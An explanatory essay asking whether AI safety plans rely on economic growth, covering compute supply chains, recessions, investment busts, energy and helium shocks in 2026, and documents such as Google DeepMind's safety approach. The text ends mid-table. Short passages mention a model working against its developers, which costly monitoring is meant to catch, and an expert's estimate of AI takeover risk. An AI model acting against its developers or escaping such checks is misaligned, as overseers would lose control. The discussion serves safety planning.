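# Do AI safety strategies assume continued economic growth?

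## Kinds of growth, kinds of contraction and kinds of safety plan

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or behaviour its makers never intended. It includes technical research, company policies, national laws and proposals for treaties. All of this uses money, electricity, computer chips and institutions that can enforce rules. Safety plans may need those things to keep growing or may only need them not to collapse, and some plans might even work better in a shrinking economy. The answer depends on the plan and on what stops growing.

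A plan contains a growth assumption if it would fail without continued growth. The assumption may be unwritten, as in a budget that relies on larger donations next year to cover next year's salaries.

### How a frontier model is made

Most safety plans concern frontier models, which are the most capable AI systems of their day, and the few companies that train them, called frontier labs. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

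A model starts as a very large set of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers step by step until the model predicts text well and carries out the tasks its developers set. Each operation is simple arithmetic, but training a recent frontier model takes about 10²⁶ of them (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a guide from the research group Epoch AI. To finish in a reasonable time, labs run hundreds of thousands of specialised chips at once.

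Compute is the usual word for this computing power. Analysts measure a single training run in operations, and the capacity of a company or country in chips. Because newer chips do far more work than old ones, analysts usually give the chip count in "H100-equivalents", after a chip that Nvidia released in 2022. Ostrovsky reports that labs use many times as much compute on experiments and on models they never release as on the final training run. The finished model also needs compute whenever somebody uses it.

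Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) describes a long production chain with few alternative suppliers at each step. Nvidia, Google and a few others design the chips. One company, TSMC, fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. Three firms make most of the fast memory used in the chips, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, builds the machines that etch the finest features onto silicon. The finished chips go into data centres, which are buildings full of servers with heavy cooling and power connections. A chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load, and AI as a whole draws tens of gigawatts, roughly what New York State needs at its peak. Energy still costs little compared with hardware, so operators who can pay for the chips can probably pay for the power.

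The AI companies for which Epoch AI could find a breakdown spend 54% to 62% of their total on chips and computing time. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their compute. Five large technology companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world total at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Anthropic's bill for computing and the infrastructure around it was almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, up from $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Labs pay these bills partly from sales and partly with money from investors who expect much larger sales later. The companies that own the data centres pay for them from the profits of older businesses, but building now absorbs most of those profits, so further expansion relies on borrowed money. AI development also depends on researchers, who find better methods that let a lab reach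 the same capability with less compute. Because of this algorithmic progress, AI can become more capable even when the supply of chips does not grow.

Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Training rewards whatever scores well, and a system can learn to score well in ways nobody wanted. For example, an assistant rewarded for confident answers may learn to sound sure when it should express doubt. Alignment researchers look for training methods that prevent this, tests that expose bad behaviour before release, and ways to interpret a model's internal workings. They need salaries, compute for experiments, and access to recent models.

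### Four things that can grow

"Growth" can mean at least four things in this subject, and their recent rates are nowhere near each other.

World output is the inflation-adjusted value of the goods and services that all countries produce in a year. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expected it to rise by 3.1% in 2026, after 3.5% in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026).

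Energy supply includes all fuels as well as electricity. Supply and use are nearly equal over a year, so demand figures can stand for both. World energy demand rose by 1.3% in 2025, according to Energy Connects' *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says*. Demand for electricity, which data centres depend on, is growing faster. The International Energy Agency's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* puts growth at 3% for 2025 and forecasts 3.6% for 2026.

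AI investment is the money going into AI companies and data centres. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, found that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together had more than $210 billion of capital spending in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Some of that spending is not on AI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts worldwide investment in AI alone at a rate approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output.

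The world's compute is its installed base of working AI chips, old and new. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that the stock roughly tripled that year. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds growth of about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

Output, energy supply and investment are amounts per year, whereas the installed base of AI chips accumulates, so it can keep rising while investment falls. In a hypothetical world, year 1 ends with an installed base of 30 million H100-equivalents, 20 million of which investors bought that year for $1,000 billion. In year 2, a fuel shortage cuts energy supply by 3%, and alarmed investors cut AI spending by 30%, to $700 billion. Output still grows by 1%, because most services use little fuel. Chips have also improved, so a dollar buys 30% more computing power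 than it did the year before, which is about the historical rate. The $700 billion therefore buys 0.7 × 20 × 1.3 = 18.2 million H100-equivalents. Operators scrap 3 million old ones, which leaves an installed base of 45.2 million.

| Invented world | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| World output | $100 trillion | $101 trillion | +1% |
| Energy supply (year 1 = 100) | 100 | 97 | −3% |
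| AI investment | $1,000 billion | $700 billion | −30% |
| Installed base (H100-equivalents) | 30 million | 45.2 million | +51% |

Compute grows by half during an investment bust. The base would shrink only if operators bought fewer than the 3 million units they scrap, which at these prices would require investment to fall below about $115 billion, a cut of nearly nine-tenths. The example assumes that data centres still get the electricity to run the chips and that the factories can deliver. If the Taiwanese plants stopped, the base would shrink even if investors offered twice the money.

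People use "slowdown" to mean a slower rise, a standstill or a fall in output, which are very different events. World output in 2026 is rising more slowly. Even in the severe scenario in the April edition of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), which would bring the world close to a global recession, output grows by around 2% a year. Some economies can still shrink while world output grows. The October forecast puts world growth at 3.1% but has Bahrain, Iraq, Kuwait and Qatar shrinking by double-digit percentages, Xinhua reports.

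A safety plan that needs the leading labs' compute to quadruple every year could be in trouble within a few years, even without a recession. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year through 2025, faster than the world's stock. This was possible because the five labs with the most compute together probably used less than half of the total. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading labs use most of the world's compute, sustaining fourfold growth would require AI investment to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. That would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up the whole economy. If investment stayed flat, the stock would still grow for years, but by less than fourfold a year.

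### Four kinds of contraction

A contraction is a lasting fall in output, energy supply or industrial capacity. Energy scarcity and supply-chain degradation fit this definition. A recession or an AI investment bust may pass in a year or two, and counts as a contraction only if the losses last. Both still belong in the comparison because a lab can run out of cash, or a research group can lose its staff, in much less than two years.

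A recession is a broad fall in economic activity lasting months to a few years. Banking crises, sharp rises in interest rates and pandemics have caused recessions. In the United States, a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) decides when each one began and ended, well after the event. The committee considers how deep, widespread and long the decline was, and NBER's *Business Cycle Dating* explains that an extreme reading on one criterion can partly make up for a weak reading on another. This is why the slump from February to April 2020 counted as a recession even though it lasted only two months. The average American recession between 1855 and 2020 lasted 17 months, according to USAFacts' *What is a recession?*, and the longest, which began in 1873, lasted 65. Sales and jobs fall first, followed by tax receipts. Returning to the earlier trend can take much longer than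 the recession itself.

An AI investment bust is a sharp fall in spending on AI companies and data centres. It begins when investors and lenders stop believing that future sales will cover their costs. It can happen without a recession, since the NBER's committee does not count a decline confined to one sector as a recession. A drop in share prices, such as technology companies had in 2026, is a warning of a bust rather than the bust itself. AI has never had a bust on the present scale, so there is no typical length. The nearest precedent is the end of the dot-com boom, when American technology shares fell for two and a half years, from March 2000 to October 2002. New funding for labs and new orders for chips disappear first. Chips already installed remain in place and may become cheaper to rent.

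Energy scarcity means that fuel or electricity stays much more expensive or harder to get for years, whereas a price spike is brief. It can result from war, blocked shipping routes, or long underinvestment in wells, power stations and grids. The 2026 disruption of the Strait of Hormuz caused the largest energy supply shock the world has faced, according to Xinhua's *Hormuz crisis reshapes global energy outlook, accelerates electrification* (2026). It will count as scarcity in this sense only if it lasts well beyond March 2027, when the IMF assumes the strait will reopen. Poor households and countries that import their fuel suffer first. Existing data centres can usually outbid them because energy is a small share of the centres' costs. New data centres are more exposed because they need grid connections, which a strained utility may be unable to provide.

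Supply-chain degradation is a lasting loss of the materials, machines or trade routes that chipmakers need to make and replace chips. A war over Taiwan, an export ban or the failure of a supplier with no substitute could cause it. It could well last the longest of the four, because a new chip factory takes years to build and equip, and its workforce takes years to train. The supply of new chips would fall first, while installed chips would wear out slowly. With nothing better on the way, labs would have every reason to keep those chips running until they broke, which could take longer than their usual time at the frontier. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model that a lab trained with it, but labs stopped using those chips for frontier models because better ones had arrived.

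### The plans and the test

Four kinds of safety plan matter here, and each has a different job to do.

- Some rules take effect at a compute threshold, a number of training operations above which a law or company policy places duties on the developer. Such a rule has to catch the models that could be dangerous and leave the rest alone.
- Labs and donors pay for safety work: testing models, studying how they fail, training new researchers. The money has to keep enough skilled people and enough compute on the problem, year after year.
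- Some plans count on alignment research finishing before very capable systems arrive. Here the thing to watch is the gap between two dates, and a contraction could move both of them.
- Governments can oversee labs at home and sign treaties with one another abroad. Inspectors then need the staff and legal powers to find violations, and states need reasons to keep to limits that a rival might break.

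We test every plan by replacing growth with one named kind of contraction and asking whether the plan still does its job, does it better, or fails. A plan that fails may only need conditions to hold steady, so we also test it at a standstill. If it fails there too, it needs growth; otherwise, it needs only the absence of collapse. Passing the test doesn't make a plan good, since a rule that never caught anything dangerous in a boom can go on catching nothing in a slump.

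Safety plans need to be tested against specific kinds of contraction because the effects can differ so much. A charity that funds alignment researchers from its technology shares might close in an investment bust but be barely affected by a shortage of new chips. Real downturns combine several kinds, since expensive oil can push a country into recession and a recession can deter investors from financing data centres. Testing each kind separately shows which loss would make the plan fail.

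## The charge that AI safety takes a stable, growing world for granted

Some critics of AI safety say the field plans for a world much like that of the recent past. In their view, researchers ask how AI systems might misbehave or help criminals but ignore the courts, power stations and shipping routes around those systems. The critics think strain on energy supplies, mineral deposits and the climate has made such institutions and infrastructure too unstable to take for granted. They attribute the oversight to training, since most AI safety researchers studied mathematics, computer science or philosophy, where students learn little about the physical resources an economy runs on. Their argument has four steps.

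1. Plans for making AI safe presuppose working institutions, available energy and intact supply chains.
2. Any of these may weaken during the years in which the plans have to work.
3. If they weaken, the plans will fail, or will mislead people about how safe they are.
4. AI safety researchers should therefore study how their plans would fare in a deteriorating world.

A safety plan can mislead people even if the AI system never changes. Suppose a lab releases a model after showing that its fifty monitoring staff catch nearly every attempt to misuse it. An investment bust then forces the lab to lay off forty of them. The published safety assessment still describes the old level of protection, and customers and regulators may keep relying on it.

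The critics also say that existing research treats social instability as an effect of AI. Some work on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects) describes how many AI-driven disruptions could gradually weaken a society until a shock causes it to collapse. The critics want researchers to start instead with a society that is already short of fuel or unable to pay its officials, and ask how that affects AI safety. They believe that nobody has done this.

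They separately object to the resources that AI consumes, and hold that a system cannot count as safe if running it depletes what people need to live. This objection concerns AI's effects on the world, and the four steps do not depend on it.

As it stands, the argument is about stability, and growth is a separate question. The four steps also don't establish the conclusion, since a problem can be real and still deserve less attention than the work researchers would have to drop to study it.

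### What a fire code assumes

The critics rely heavily on what the field's documents leave out, which is weak evidence on its own. A city's fire code may require wide stairs without mentioning recessions, but this doesn't mean the code assumes economic growth, because the stairs stay just as wide in a recession.

Now suppose the fire code also requires a yearly inspection of every building, and general taxes pay the inspectors' wages. The code then depends on the city's budget not collapsing, even though it contains nothing about the economy. If fees on new buildings pay the wages instead, the dependence is stronger. Each new building must be inspected every year, so the fees from a constant amount of construction will eventually fall short, and the city needs construction to keep growing.

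A document can therefore relate to growth in three ways. It may state growth as an assumption, its plan may depend on growth without the document saying so, or it may leave growth out because the plan doesn't need it. Searching the text for words such as "energy" or "recession" will find only the stated assumptions. To tell the other two cases apart, one has to ask who does the work the plan requires and who pays them.

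### Google DeepMind's stated assumptions

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's strategy for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system that performs at least as well as the top 1% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. The paper is unusually open about the strategy's five assumptions: developers will keep to today's general methods, AI will not stop improving at the human level, nobody knows when very powerful systems will arrive, AI may speed up its own development, and steady increases in compute and research effort will not produce sudden leaps in ability.

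The assumption about today's methods depends on a forecast of growth. Shah and colleagues argue that compute, data and algorithmic efficiency can plausibly keep growing at recent rates until about 2030. The compute used in the largest training runs would then grow roughly fourfold every year. By comparison, mobile phones doubled each year at the peak of their spread, and solar capacity grew 1.5-fold. The paper cites a study which concluded that the United States could probably supply the one to five gigawatts a developer would need for a training run in 2030 with 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

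This is a stated assumption about growth, but the strategy would not collapse without it. Shah and colleagues consider what would happen if progress became very slow before AI became dangerous. They say much of their research would lose its relevance, but the approach would "fail relatively gracefully" because there would also be less need for it.

The failure is graceful only if the stall comes early enough. If a contraction arrives after labs have built dangerous models, those models keep their abilities while the labs lose the income that pays for guarding them. Part of Google DeepMind's strategy is to assume that a model may be working against its developers and to monitor what it does. A cheap monitor would check everything and pass the most suspicious cases to a more thorough process, in which AI systems help people judge whether an action was acceptable. Shah and colleagues expect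 this thorough process to be costly. A lab short of cash could save money by passing on fewer cases, and nobody outside the lab would see a difference. The strategy therefore works only if somebody can keep paying for the checks, a condition it leaves unstated. Steady funding would be enough if the amount of AI activity to check stayed steady, but if that activity kept growing, the cost would grow with it.

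The strategy's dependence on working institutions is more explicit. Shah and colleagues call technical solutions only half of the picture and want effective governance alongside them. They exclude harms that arise from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, partly because preventing those harms often takes new norms or institutions that a developer can't create alone. They don't say what happens to the strategy if outside institutions lack the money or time to help.

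Google DeepMind carries out its misuse strategy through its Frontier Safety Framework. According to Shah and colleagues, the lab tests whether a model can cause severe harm and, if it can, adds security measures and limits on use. Because these measures depend on what the model can do, the framework works the same way whether capabilities rise quickly or slowly. However, the lab must still employ skilled testers when a dangerous model appears.

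### Shortages in the *International AI Safety Report*

The charge of neglect looks weakest against the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that drew on more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The report cites forecasts that the compute behind the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030 without running into hard limits on energy, chips or data. But it says that chip production is unlikely to hold these models back before 2030 if investment continues at its present level, and that nobody knows whether it will. If the money already spent doesn't bring in enough revenue, companies may cut their spending sharply, and further progress would then depend more on better methods than on more chips.

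The review also includes four scenarios for 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). In the first, progress stalls, with a large drop in AI investment among the possible causes, and AI systems in 2030 still need a lot of human help. In the second, progress slows as investors see lower returns and developers run short of hardware, energy and natural resources. In the other two, progress continues at its recent pace or accelerates. Bengio and colleagues consider all four plausible and say it is essential that policymakers plan for several of them.

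One of the field's central documents includes both an investment bust and an energy shortage, as factors that could slow AI. The scenarios describe what AI systems could do in 2030, but they don't cover whether a safety institute would still have its staff, or whether a government facing fuel queues would still enforce its AI laws.

The same review has a chapter on "societal resilience", which it defines as the ability of societies to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks and harms from AI. Its examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA to stop people from buying the materials for a weapon, stockpiling vaccines and keeping offline backups of computer systems. As the critics say, these shocks come from AI, but many of the measures would help against other shocks too. A hospital can restore its records from a backup whether it lost them to an AI-assisted attack or a power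 failure. But somebody has to replace expired vaccines and maintain the backups, so these measures also depend on the unstated condition that public services can still afford the upkeep.

Two features of the review make its omissions weaker evidence for the charge. It recommends no policies, so it isn't a plan that could fail. The organisers also chose to limit it to risks at the frontier of AI capability, whereas the previous edition, in 2025, dealt with environmental impacts as well.

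### The Singapore research agendas

Critics often point instead to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda that more than 100 participants from 11 countries discussed at a conference in April 2025. They note that it leaves out resource limits and material supply chains. But the paper covers only technical research on general-purpose AI and expressly excludes policy research, so we can infer little from the omission about whether its writers assume continued growth.

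Parts of the agenda are relevant to the charge. Song and colleagues want investment in safety research to accelerate so that it keeps pace with commercially driven growth in AI's abilities. They take that growth as given, and their request depends on someone having the money. If a bust slowed the growth of AI's abilities and cut safety budgets by the same proportion, the field might be no worse off, but it would fall further behind if donors and labs cut safety first.

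The agenda also includes assessing whether critical systems keep functioning despite human error, insider threats and the failure of single components. The same research could cover a fuel shortage or a supplier's bankruptcy. The section on resilience, though, has the usual focus on disruption that AI makes possible, and calls for stronger economic, biological and information-security infrastructure to withstand it.

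A second conference in May 2026 led to a revised agenda, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). It promoted societal resilience to one of four main research areas, alongside risk assessment, development and control, because incidents of misuse and malfunction had become more common, so the source of the trouble is again AI. Bengio and colleagues want institutions to get better at recovering from disruptions, and they doubt whether existing institutions will adapt fast enough to AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human supervision. That doubt conflicts with the charge that the field takes working institutions for granted. But their concern is the speed of AI, which is a different problem from a government losing a fifth of its tax revenue.

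The documents support the critics' claim about the direction of research better than their claim about hidden assumptions. Researchers have considered how scarcity could limit AI and how AI could threaten society, but they haven't explained how scarcity would affect the safeguards.

### Which safeguards would weaken

Some AI safeguards need almost no upkeep, so the claim that safety plans would fail in a poorer or less stable world is too broad. For example, a developer can remove instructions for making weapons from a model's training text. Bengio and colleagues describe such filtering as currently the hardest safeguard to remove from an open-weight model, which anyone can download. After training, nobody has to pay to maintain this safeguard. Similarly, if researchers ever learn to train a model whose goals reliably match its users' goals, a recession won't change the model's goals.

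Other safeguards are services that stop when the people or machines running them stop. Labs have to monitor users every day, software companies have to patch flaws as attackers find them, and someone has to read the incident reports. An economic contraction would affect these safeguards first. A strategy that combines both kinds would then lose some of its safeguards, and a safety assessment that still counted all of them would overstate the protection.

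An economic contraction can also hold back lasting safeguards that are still unfinished. For example, nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a very capable model has the right goals, and finding out depends on years of funded research.

### Earlier arguments about energy decline

People close to the field raised the possibility of physical decline before the present boom. *The great energy descent (short version)* (2022) summarises a series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and includes many AI safety researchers. The series argues that oil production will fall before 2040, that alternatives cannot grow fast enough to replace it, and that a long recession will probably follow. Its author puts the chance of a lasting fall in available energy in the coming decades at more than 85%.

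The series is almost hopeful about AI, suggesting that energy decline could prevent the development of very advanced systems. It also suggests that human-made threats to human survival are a problem only for a society that uses a lot of energy. On this view, finding new energy sources might make extinction more likely by giving people more time to build dangerous technologies.

The summary won a prize in a contest for criticism of effective altruism, so the community did not ignore it, but not everyone agreed with it. The author reports a long exchange with David Denkenberger, a co-founder of ALLFED, an organisation that studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe. Denkenberger expected companies to expand any energy technology already on the market, because shortages would make it enormously profitable. The author replied that energy prices cannot rise far before customers can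 no longer pay, which limits how much anyone will invest. The second step of the critics' argument depends largely on this dispute and on the evidence about particular fuels and minerals.

A similar exchange took place on LessWrong, a forum with a long history of discussing AI risk, under the title *What is the probability that future AI development will be seriously delayed or ended by energy decline*. In the most detailed replies, commenters pointed out that oil is mainly used for transport and rarely for generating electricity, so coal and gas matter more for data centres. They also argued that rising prices push people towards substitutes, and that the rest of the switch to renewable energy faces hard engineering problems and even harder political ones, but no physical barrier.

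Both discussions are about whether an energy shortage would stop AI from arriving. The critics can fairly say that this leaves their own question open, because neither discussion covers a world in which powerful AI arrives anyway while the institutions meant to supervise it are running short of money and fuel.

### Is there time for decline to matter?

Many AI safety researchers would answer the critics that the danger from AI is more immediate than that of economic decline. Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI systems from human feedback, said in November 2026 that he sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, as Forbes Australia reported in *"Sock puppets"* (2026). If he is right, a decline that unfolds over decades comes too late to matter. If the world's energy supply began to shrink by 2% a year today, 94% of it would remain after three years. Over the same period,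 the world's stock of AI chips would become 36 times as large if it kept growing at its recent rate of 3.3-fold a year. A researcher who expects a crisis that soon has good reason to leave problems such as declining ore grades to others.

This is a strong reply to warnings about slow decline, but it doesn't cover sudden losses. Investors can abandon an industry within months, and a war can quickly cut off fuel, as happened when the Strait of Hormuz closed in 2026. Either could happen within Christiano's three years. The dates are also uncertain. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, but say they are highly uncertain. And if humanity gets through the first dangerous years, it will have to keep its safeguards working for decades with whatever energy and institutions it then has.

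Another reply is that the danger may shrink along with the economy. Fewer new chips and less investment should mean fewer leaps in capability, which is why Google DeepMind's strategy could fail gracefully. But this reply holds only for models that nobody has built yet, because existing models would remain in a slump. Bengio and colleagues point out in the *International AI Safety Report* that once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), nobody can recall every copy. The best open-weight models are only 3 to 12 months behind the most advanced closed ones, according to estimates in the 2026 Singapore agenda. If a bust followed the release of such a model, criminals would still have it, and fewer people might be working to stop them. Whether total risk would rise or fall depends on how these effects balance and on how a contraction affects the rivalry between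 labs and between states.

A last objection is that AI safety has few researchers to spare, and energy analysts and economists already study shortages. The critics themselves admit they are unsure how much their question would change the field's priorities. Mineral depletion may well change them very little, since it is hard to name a decision that an alignment researcher would make differently this year because of it. An investment bust is more relevant because it could come soon and is already in the field's own scenarios. A lab could prepare for one now by deciding which safeguards it would refuse to cut and setting aside the money to run them.

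## How energy and material shortages reach AI computing

A shortage of fuel or materials can reduce AI computing by slowing the factories that make new chips or by leaving data centres without electricity. A data centre without power stops as soon as its backup runs out, but chips already installed would keep working for years if the factories stopped.

The war in the Middle East tested both routes in 2026. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the passage out of the Persian Gulf, which had carried about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade as well as Qatar's exports of gas and helium. AI investment kept rising anyway. This is good evidence about sudden shocks, but much weaker evidence about the decades-long decline that worries the critics of AI safety.

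### From gas wells to chip factories

A chip factory builds circuits on thin silicon discs called wafers, in hundreds of steps that need steady electricity and very pure chemicals and gases. A distant energy shock can reach the factory through its helium supply. Producers get helium as a by-product of natural gas, so when a gas plant shuts down, its helium output stops too, whatever price buyers offer. The Oman Observer's *A helium shortage threatens the chip industry* (2026) explains that helium cools the wafer from below while a machine etches circuits into it, and that factories also use the gas to flush out toxic residue. In 财联社's *美伊冲突以来，氦气价格已翻三倍* (2026), a Chinese news report on helium prices, an executive at the American chipmaker Polar estimates that 40% to 50% of the machines in a chip factory use helium.

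Suppliers ship helium as a liquid close to absolute zero, in containers insulated with liquid nitrogen. Once the nitrogen has boiled away, the helium warms and expands dangerously, so a factory can keep only about six weeks' supply, though TSMC has more than two months' worth, according to a Taiwanese press report cited by the research firm TrendForce. Gas suppliers store far more in underground salt caverns. Petroni and Orru, in *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers*, quote an analyst at the rating agency Moody's who says the caverns hold more than the chip industry uses in a year.

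Recycling makes these stocks last longer. TSMC recovers 80% to 90% of the helium it uses, according to *The Iran War's Helium disconnect update* (Hutcheson, 2026). Raising recovery from 80% to 90% halves the helium a factory has to buy, from a fifth of what it uses to a tenth.

Chip factories also depend on fuel for their electricity. Taiwan generates a large part of its power from imported gas, and before the war it bought about a third of that gas from Qatar. Gas is expensive to store as a liquid, and in recent years Taiwan has required importers to keep only about 11 days' supply. After that, the island needs cargoes from elsewhere or more power from coal. Even a short power cut can ruin the wafers in progress and disrupt the machines. When a winter storm overwhelmed the Texas grid in February 2021, the local utility told Samsung to shut its factory in Austin, and production took more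 than a month to return to normal.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 closed plants that had purified about half of the world's chip-grade neon, which chip factories need for the lasers that print circuits. Chipmakers coped by drawing on stocks, recycling more neon and finding other suppliers.

### From power stations to data centres

In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) puts data centres' electricity consumption at 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) in 2025 and expects about 950 TWh in 2030. Their demand rose by 17% in 2025, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. These figures cover all data centres, including those that do no AI work.

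Data centres still use a small share of the world's electricity. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) reports world consumption of 28,600 TWh in 2025, so data centres used about 1.7% of it. Their share would be around 3% in 2030. Data centre consumption is expected to grow by an average of 93 TWh a year, less than a tenth of the roughly 1,000 TWh a year that renewable generation should add, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030*.

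A world total doesn't guarantee power at a particular site, and developers also have to wait for equipment and grid connections. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines among the bottlenecks, along with memory chips and advanced packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into one unit. It charts the delays in years. Because of these delays, the IEA's central forecast for 2030 has barely changed since 2025, despite the boom in spending.

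Most of these queues exist because demand for the equipment has grown faster than factories' capacity to make it. A recession could therefore shorten the wait for a transformer, while deteriorating supply chains would lengthen it.

| What stops | What can replace it | How long the stock lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Helium deliveries to a chip factory | Tanks on site, more recycling | About six weeks, or over two months at TSMC |
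| Helium from a major producer | Underground caverns, other producers | Over a year of chipmakers' use |
| Gas for Taiwan's power stations | Stored gas, cargoes from elsewhere, coal | About 11 days |
| Grid power at a data centre | Batteries, then diesel generators | Usually a day or two without new fuel |
| Deliveries of new AI chips | The installed base | Years |

Reserves of electricity are smaller than those of other inputs, so a sudden loss of power affects AI faster than any other shortage. Given years to adapt, though, a country can generate electricity from many sources, while nobody has found a practical replacement for helium in chipmaking.

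### What happened when the strait closed

The war began on 28 February 2026, and the IMF warned in April that it could cause an energy crisis "on an unprecedented scale". By October the IMF assumed that oil would average $95.74 a barrel in 2026, which Xinhua reports is about 41% more than in 2025.

The damage to world output was smaller than one might expect from these prices. The IMF estimated in October that the closure would have cut world growth by 0.9 percentage points in 2026 if supply had not adjusted. But Gulf producers rerouted some of their output, other countries pumped more, and buyers drew down their inventories. The world economy also needs less oil for each dollar of output than it used to. Together, these factors reduced the estimated loss to about 0.3 points. Losses were much more severe in the Gulf, where the IMF expected Saudi Arabia's economy to shrink by 3.3% and several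 smaller producers to do far worse.

Helium was the more direct threat to AI. Iranian strikes on Ras Laffan, Qatar's main gas complex, and the closure of the strait cut off about 30% of world supply. The closure also stranded about 200 of the special containers used to ship it, so even suppliers who had helium could struggle to deliver it. Taiwan looked badly exposed because its chipmakers bought nearly 88% of their rare-gas imports, which include helium, from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier, according to *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026).

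Helium prices on the spot market, where buyers pay for immediate delivery, more than doubled early in the war and had tripled by October, to between $600 and $1,200 per thousand cubic feet. Most chipmakers were better protected because they buy on long-term contracts, whose prices rose less. Japan's largest industrial gas supplier, Nippon Sanso, raised its helium prices by an average of more than 30% from July, according to DIGITIMES's *China moves to build helium reserve* (2026). The American chipmaker GlobalFoundries expected the shortage to cut its profit margin by about half a percentage point each quarter.

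Chip production held up. Ten weeks into the war, Hutcheson found no measurable effect on the industry's sales or output. TSMC made a record profit in the third quarter, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026). *台积电法说会* (张, 2026) reports from TSMC's October earnings call that the company expects its revenue to grow by about 44% in 2026 and has nearly 25 construction projects under way. Higher prices may explain some of that growth, but growth this large is hard to reconcile with idle factories. Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) quotes a chemist who had heard of no plant closures by November, although one of Polar's three suppliers was limiting deliveries.

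Chipmakers coped by changing suppliers. By July the United States had become the leading source of helium and similar gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). American helium exports have grown by 70% since the war began. But a supplier can stop selling for political reasons as well as physical ones. Russia restricted its helium exports in April, and China temporarily banned exports on 10 July. *China's temporary helium export ban* (Hsiao, 2026) interprets the ban as a sign that Beijing did not expect the risks to ease quickly. China still imports much of its helium (Li, 2026, *China reshapes helium supply chain as semiconductor demand rises, import risks persist*), so its ban probably reduced world supply only slightly. An American ban would be far more serious now that Asian factories have switched to American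 gas. The United States also lost a buffer against shortages when it finished selling its federal helium system in 2024. It added helium to its list of critical materials in October 2026. According to *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors* (St. John, 2026), this will make more federal financing available to producers.

Chip companies use about a quarter of the world's helium, and in past shortages they outbid drug companies and hospitals for it. In a New York Times article reprinted by the Oman Observer, a former gas executive said that "they'll outbid anybody", because shutting a factory costs so much more than the gas. If supply falls from 100 units to 70 and chipmakers still take their 25, everyone else gets 45 units instead of 75, a cut of 40%. Stocks and extra American output made the real cut smaller. If chipmakers could always outbid other buyers, world supply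 would have to fall by more than three-quarters before they ran short. In practice, export bans and a lack of containers would leave them short sooner.

Chip buyers bid against each other in the same way. According to S&P Global's *Helium supply risk re-emerges as a strategic threat to advanced semiconductor manufacturing*, an immediate shutdown is less of a danger than factories gradually shifting scarce capacity to their highest-margin products. AI chips are among the most profitable products these factories make, so carmakers and phone companies would probably feel a moderate shortage first.

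### Why AI investment kept rising

The five technology companies that the IEA follows spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and the agency expected this to rise a further 75% in 2026, to more than $700 billion. The war gave these companies little reason to stop, because most of their new data centres are in the United States, which produces its own gas, and customers were asking for more computing than the companies could supply.

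The AI boom also softened the war's effect on the world economy. *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (Lawder, 2026) reports that the IMF credited strong AI investment with offsetting the energy shock and raised its forecasts for countries that supply AI hardware, such as South Korea and Malaysia. The 3.1% growth forecast for 2026 is therefore poor evidence that the world could absorb a similar energy shock during an AI investment bust, when falling investment would add to the shock instead of partly offsetting it.

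### How far AI companies can outbid other users

Electricity adds little to the cost of running an AI chip. Suppose a chip draws 1,000 watts, or 1,500 with the rest of the server, the network and the cooling, and costs $60,000 together with its share of the servers, network and building. That comes to $40 billion per gigawatt, within the range companies have given for recent projects. If the equipment lasts five years, it costs $12,000 a year before interest. Running the chip all year uses 1.5 × 8,760 = 13,140 kilowatt-hours. At $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, a little more than large industrial customers in the United States have typically paid, that electricity costs $1,314.

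| Yearly cost per chip | Electricity at $0.10 | Electricity at $0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment and building | $12,000 | $12,000 |
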